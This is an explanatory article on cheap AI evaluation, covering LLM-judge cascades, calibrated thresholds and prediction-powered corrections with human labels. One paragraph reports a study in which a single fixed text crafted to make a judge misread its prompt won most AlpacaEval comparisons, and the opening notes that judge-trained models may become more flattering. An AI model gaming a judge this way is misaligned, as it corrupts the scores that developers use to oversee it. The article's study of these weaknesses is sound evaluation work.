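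Oh and colleagues found no comparable drop in benchmark accuracy with judges from the GPT-5 family. This is encouraging, but benchmark accuracy can only detect damage to general ability, not answers that have become longer, more flattering or more confident without becoming more useful. No people rated the results. The models being trained also had at most seven billion parameters, and training lasted only 625 steps.

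A deliberate search can find weaknesses in language-model judges that ordinary training misses. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote one fixed text, designed to make the judge misread its prompt, and submitted it as the answer to every question in several popular chatbot benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the text had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length.

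## How can cheap proxies and judges be used together?

Evaluators can use an automatic score to decide which outputs need a judge's verdict, while still getting a verdict on every output. They can also combine automatic scores for thousands of outputs with a small set of human labels. This gives a more trustworthy average than the first method, but no verdicts on individual outputs.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a stronger judge

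A cascade runs evaluators from cheapest to most expensive, and each one passes on the cases it can't decide. For the council's notices, a parser and a schema check would come first. A notice that fails either check goes no further. Every notice that passes both goes to a cheap judge, because valid form is little evidence that the content is correct. The cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and escalates the others to a strong judge or a person.

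If the two judges cost c₁ and c₂ per output and the cheap one escalates a share e, the cost per output is

c₁ + e × c₂

With judges at $0.05 and $12 per thousand outputs, escalating 30% costs $3.65 per thousand, less than a third of the strong judge's price.

A cascade's verdicts can differ from the strong judge's only on the outputs that the cheap judge settles. Suppose the cheap judge settles 700 of 1,000 outputs. Of those, it gets 15 wrong that the strong judge would have gotten right, and 12 right that the strong judge would have gotten wrong. The cascade therefore makes three more mistakes than the strong judge alone, which lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

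### JEV as the first judge

JEV, from the company TypeSafe, is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared it with 16 other judges, including GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. JEV cost $0.044 per thousand verdicts, or 0.36% of GPT-6's $12.18, and its median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89. These are their accuracies on the benchmarks' own labels:

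| Task | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Is an answer supported by the evidence? (HaluEval) | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Does a final answer match the reference? | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Hard questions of correctness (JudgeBench) | 78.6% | 93.1% |
| Wrong answer written more elaborately (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 90.1% |

JEV stayed within three points on tasks where a judge can decide just by reading the text. It trailed by more when the judge had to work something out: 7 points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Elaborate writing also misled it. On RM-Bench, it trailed by 6.4 points when both answers had the same style and by 13.5 when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

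In the cascade, JEV judges each pair in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the larger average reaches a threshold, JEV's verdict is used. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs, then applied it to the first two sets below. For the last two, they ran the cascade live on new pairs, with a stricter threshold for each set, chosen using 100 labels.

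| Test set | Pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1,340 | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 270 | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 400 | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, answers by Claude | 170 | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 91% |

On the first two sets combined, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its fee. On JudgeBench alone, it kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a third of the fee. The savings shrink on hard material because JEV's confidence is low more often, so the cascade sends more cases to GPT-6.

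Correcting the labels on RewardBench could remove some or all of the cascade's lead there. When a team member checked disputed items without seeing the labels or verdicts, GPT-6 came out 3 points ahead of JEV instead of level with it.

### How much does the confidence score contribute?

Across Li and colleagues' public tasks, a cascade with the 0.9 threshold scored 90.2%, while escalating items at random for the same money scored 89.0%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found no such benefit when judges decided whether a document supported each of 495 claims. JEV scored 73.3% and GPT-6 73.8%, averaged so that supported and unsupported claims count equally. A cascade of the two scored 74.1% at a third of GPT-6's price, but random escalation did just as well.

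The two results are consistent. If two judges are about equally accurate on a task, any mixture of their verdicts is too, so choosing which cases to escalate adds little unless the confidence score is very good at finding errors. The choice matters more when the first judge is clearly weaker.

Systems with equal accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. In the same study, JEV accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, GPT-6 14.1% and the cascade 19.2%. The cascade would therefore be worse than GPT-6 at keeping false statements off a website, even though the two have nearly the same accuracy.

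A cascade can't correct an error that both judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that when three low-priced language models judged the cases behind JEV's most confident errors, 96% of their verdicts repeated the error, compared with about half expected from independent judges. Even with the best possible thresholds, cascades from JEV to these models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, so their main benefit is lower cost.

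Measuring a cascade against its strong judge also makes it look safer than it is, because errors that both judges make aren't counted. In Li and colleagues' data, JEV was completely confident about 2,332 items, and JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but two of them. According to the benchmarks' labels, both were wrong on about 50. Only people checking a sample of the accepted verdicts could find such errors.

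### Why confidence must be calibrated

A judge's confidence is calibrated if verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Calibration makes it possible to set a threshold from costs. Let q be the probability that a verdict is right, L the cost of a wrong verdict and c the cost of the next evaluator, who is nearly always right. Escalation then pays if

(1 − q) × L > c

If a wrong notice costs $5 to correct and a human check costs 50 cents, every verdict with q below 0.9 should go to a person. If the judge reports 0.95 for verdicts that are right only 80% of the time, the rule accepts them without a check, which saves 50 cents per verdict but adds an expected $1 in corrections.

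A threshold set using local labels can correct for a confidence score that is too high or too low, as long as the score still ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. JEV's confidence did not do this on 200 free-form answers with no reference. It averaged 0.91, but JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.498 for detecting its own errors, which is chance level, so no threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4 did little better on the same answers, with 56% agreement and an average confidence of 0.96.

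Even where the ranking is good, the right threshold varies between benchmarks. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate no items on RewardBench, 11% on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench. Li and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which uses one fitted constant to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. When they fitted the constant on a small sample, the probabilities for new items improved on HaluEval but got worse on the other two benchmarks.

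Their advice is to choose the threshold on about 100 labelled items from the application itself. For each candidate threshold, score every item +1 if the cascade is right and the strong judge wrong, −1 if the reverse, and 0 otherwise. With d̄ for the average of these scores and s for their standard deviation, take the cheapest threshold for which

d̄ − 1.645 × s/√n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, and a threshold passes only if this estimate shows a loss of at most two points. If the cascade loses two items in 100 and gains none, d̄ is −0.02 but the left side is −0.043, so the threshold fails. In simulations, thresholds chosen by d̄ alone lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of trials, compared with about 5% for this rule.

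The items used to choose a threshold shouldn't also be used to report the result. Do Rosario and Atef's cascade scored 75.8% when they used the same claims for both, 1.7 points more than when they used separate claims.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Often a developer needs one number for a system, such as its average quality, instead of a verdict on each output. Suppose N outputs have a cheap score f, and people label n of them, drawn at random, with a quality score Y. The simplest way to combine the two is

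estimate = (average of f over all N outputs) + (average of Y − f over the n labelled outputs)

For example, an automatic judge gives 5,000 notices an average score of 0.80. On 100 notices labelled by people, the judge's average is 0.82 and the human average is 0.70. The judge therefore overrates these notices by 0.12, and the corrected estimate for the full set is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. The estimate is lower than the human average because the labelled notices happened to be slightly better than usual, according to the judge's scores.

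This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended to quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. The cheap score f can have any bias, because on average the first term equals the mean of f and the second equals the mean of Y minus the mean of f, so f cancels, leaving the mean of Y.

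How precise the estimate is depends on the correlation ρ between f and Y. Give f a weight λ in both terms. If N is much larger than n, the first term hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is that of Y − λf divided by n:

(σ² + λ²σ_f² − 2λρσσ_f) / n

Here σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and cheap scores. The variance is smallest at λ = ρσ/σ_f, where it equals

σ²(1 − ρ²) / n

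Human labels alone would give σ²/n, so each label is now worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels:

| Correlation between cheap and human scores | Worth of each label |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |

If the weight λ is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, the variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so using the proxy scores reduces the variance only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5, and increases it when ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ automatically from the data.

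When researchers first tried this on generated text, it reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13%. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used it under the older name of control variates to evaluate summaries and answers to questions. One reason for the small savings was weak metrics. For example, ROUGE-L correlated with human judgement at 0.31 on one system's answers.

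The other reason was disagreement among raters. If γ is the variance due to raters divided by the variance in true quality, and ρ is the correlation with true quality, each label is worth

(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

For ratings of overall summary quality, γ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could only have halved the number of labels needed. When people edited the summaries instead, and the number of edits served as the score, γ was 0.36 and a perfect metric could have reduced the number of labels by a factor of 3.8. Clearer instructions for raters may therefore reduce the number of labels needed as much as a better metric would.

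### The labels must be a random sample

The correction works only if the labelled items are a random draw from the outputs whose average it estimates. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) likewise states that the same estimator requires labelled and unlabelled items to come from one distribution.

Human labels collected in a cascade break this condition, because people label only the cases escalated as uncertain. Suppose the judge overrates notices by 0.20 in the 20% of cases that it escalates and by 0.02 in the rest. Its average error is then 0.056. A correction based only on escalated notices subtracts 0.20, which makes the estimate too low by 0.144. To avoid this, people can also label a random sample of the accepted notices, with each label weighted by one over its probability of selection.

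If an automatic scorer is trained on the same labels used to correct it, it will look more accurate on them than it is. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by splitting the labels into parts and using each part to correct a model trained on the others. They found that this gives more precise estimates than setting aside some of the labels for training.

### Causal Judge Evaluation: calibrating a cheap judge

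*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) combined such a correction with calibration. Five set-ups of Llama models answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano scored every answer, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, provided the reference scores. No people rated the answers, so the results only show how well a cheap judge can stand in for a stronger one.

The method learns a curve that predicts the GPT-5 score from each cheap score. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls. The version that ranked systems best also accounted for answer length, since judges favour long answers.

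The method put 99% of system pairs in the right order when GPT-5 labeled 5% of the answers to about 5,000 prompts. This cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer. Across all the sample sizes and shares of labeled answers tested, the method ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

The gain in ranking is modest because the uncorrected cheap judge already averaged 91%. The comparison also covered only ten pairs of systems, four of which included a system that the researchers had instructed to be unhelpful. Calibration improved the scores themselves more, cutting the typical error by about 70% with the unhelpful system excluded. The 95% confidence intervals from uncorrected scores never contained the true value, while those from the full method contained it about 95% of the time.

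The 14-fold saving also depends on learning the curve from one system and reusing it for the other four. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend auditing each new system with 50 to 200 fresh labels, to test whether the average difference between the standard and the converted score is zero. Three systems passed, and the unhelpful one failed because the converted scores overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still ranked last. In a separate test on code, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 0.065 even after calibration.

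Calibration can also fail when only the mix of outputs changes. In a test on pairs of answers, the first answer won about half the time. When the researchers calibrated on data in which it won 30% or 70% of the time, the estimates were off by 0.14 in one direction or the other. An audit can detect such an error in the average, but it could still miss errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

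### Should anyone still use similarity scores?

Practitioners disagree about how to combine proxies and judges. The hamel.dev FAQ on evaluating AI applications (2025) calls BERTScore, ROUGE and cosine similarity "not useful for evaluating LLM outputs in most AI applications", with exceptions for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is. It recommends reading real outputs, listing what goes wrong, and writing a pass/fail test for each kind of failure. In its example of an assistant for estate agents, a code assertion can check the calendar to catch offers of unavailable viewings, and a judge can catch the assistant confusing one type of client with another. A similarity score would probably miss both errors.

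Future AGI, a company whose evaluation software includes an embedding similarity function, would keep similarity as a quick check that outputs meet a minimum standard when a clean reference exists. It agrees that a similarity score can't replace a judge on subjective criteria.

Similarity scores are better suited to regression alarms, which warn that a new version of a system may be worse than the last. Both versions answer the same requests, so a bias that affects them equally cancels out when their scores are compared. If the change in similarity varies between notices with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average change over 200 notices has a standard error of 0.007. A drop of 0.02 is almost three times that, so it is unlikely to be chance. It could mean that a new prompt is producing notices that are half empty or in the wrong language.

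The alarm would probably miss wrong months, which assertions should check for, and it might go off if a better model paraphrased more. Neither source measures how well such alarms work. Adding one takes almost no work, but the absence of an alarm isn't enough reason to release.

### What do falling prices change?

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on a mathematics competition to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

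If prices fell 13-fold a year, verdicts as good as GPT-6's would drop from $12.18 per thousand to $0.94 in one year and $0.07 in two, close to what JEV costs now. Strong judges already differ widely in price. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 and was slightly more accurate on the public tasks of Li and colleagues. Better engineering can also reduce costs. Microsoft cut the output of some judges by about 30% just by having them return verdicts in a compact table format instead of JSON.

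But anyone who always uses the newest judge may not save money. In Li and colleagues' price test, a thousand verdicts cost $1.95 with GPT-4.1, $4.19 with GPT-5.2, $6.09 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $12.18 with GPT-6. Developers whose systems keep improving may need increasingly capable judges.

Price is already a weak reason to evaluate a thousand summaries with ROUGE instead of a judge, but it still matters in training, as does speed. The chatbot experiment with BLEU as the reward scored 40,000 answers in a single run. Scoring them with GPT-6 instead would cost about $490, and developers usually need many runs.

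Some reasons for using cheap scores are unrelated to price, such as the need for valid JSON or for scores that someone can reproduce next year. Human labels are also unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as judges do, so cheaper judges are most valuable for reducing the number of labels needed. Replacing a score that has a 0.5 correlation with human labels with one that has a 0.7 correlation cuts that number by about a third.

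### A protocol for one application

Suppose the council's system handles 10,000 decisions a month, writes two drafts of a notice for each, and publishes the draft with the higher proxy score. The following steps would test that score and set up a cascade to check the notices.

1. **Sample.** Draw 200 decisions at random from a month's work and keep both drafts of each. Complaints are a good source of failure types, but mixing them into the sample would bias any average.
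2. **Label.** People who know the council's work compare each draft with the decision, without seeing its scores, and record a pass or a fail with the reason. A second person labels 50 of the decisions again, to measure disagreement. Common failures that code can detect become assertions, such as a check that the month in the notice also occurs in the decision.
3. **Measure agreement within each decision.** The useful cases are those where one draft passed and the other failed. If there are 40 of these and the score prefers the right draft in 28, its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56 to 84%. That may call for more labels. Landesberg recommends always reporting the pooled and within-prompt correlations, the recovery, and how often the score picks the best answer.
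4. **Set the thresholds.** Run the cheap and strong judges on all the labelled drafts. Choose the escalation threshold on half of the decisions with the pessimistic rule above, and check it on the other half. If road closures turn out to be easy and planning decisions hard, each needs its own threshold and its own labels.
5. **Hold out a measure.** Each month, people check 100 published notices chosen at random. Nobody uses these results to select drafts, tune prompts or set thresholds. At a pass rate of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±8 points, and a judge that correlates with people at 0.7 can narrow it to ±6 through the correction described above. If the cheap score keeps rising while this pass rate doesn't, the council should stop tuning against that score.
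6. **Retest after every change of model, prompt or judge.** A new judge can score the stored drafts again, and the old labels still apply. A new writing model needs new drafts and new labels. If the differences between human and converted scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, an audit with 100 labels has a margin of ±0.08, so it could easily miss a bias as large as GPT-4o mini's 0.065. A hosted judge needs occasional retesting even if nobody has announced a change, since seven of JEV's 350 verdicts on JudgeBench differed between two rounds of the same study.
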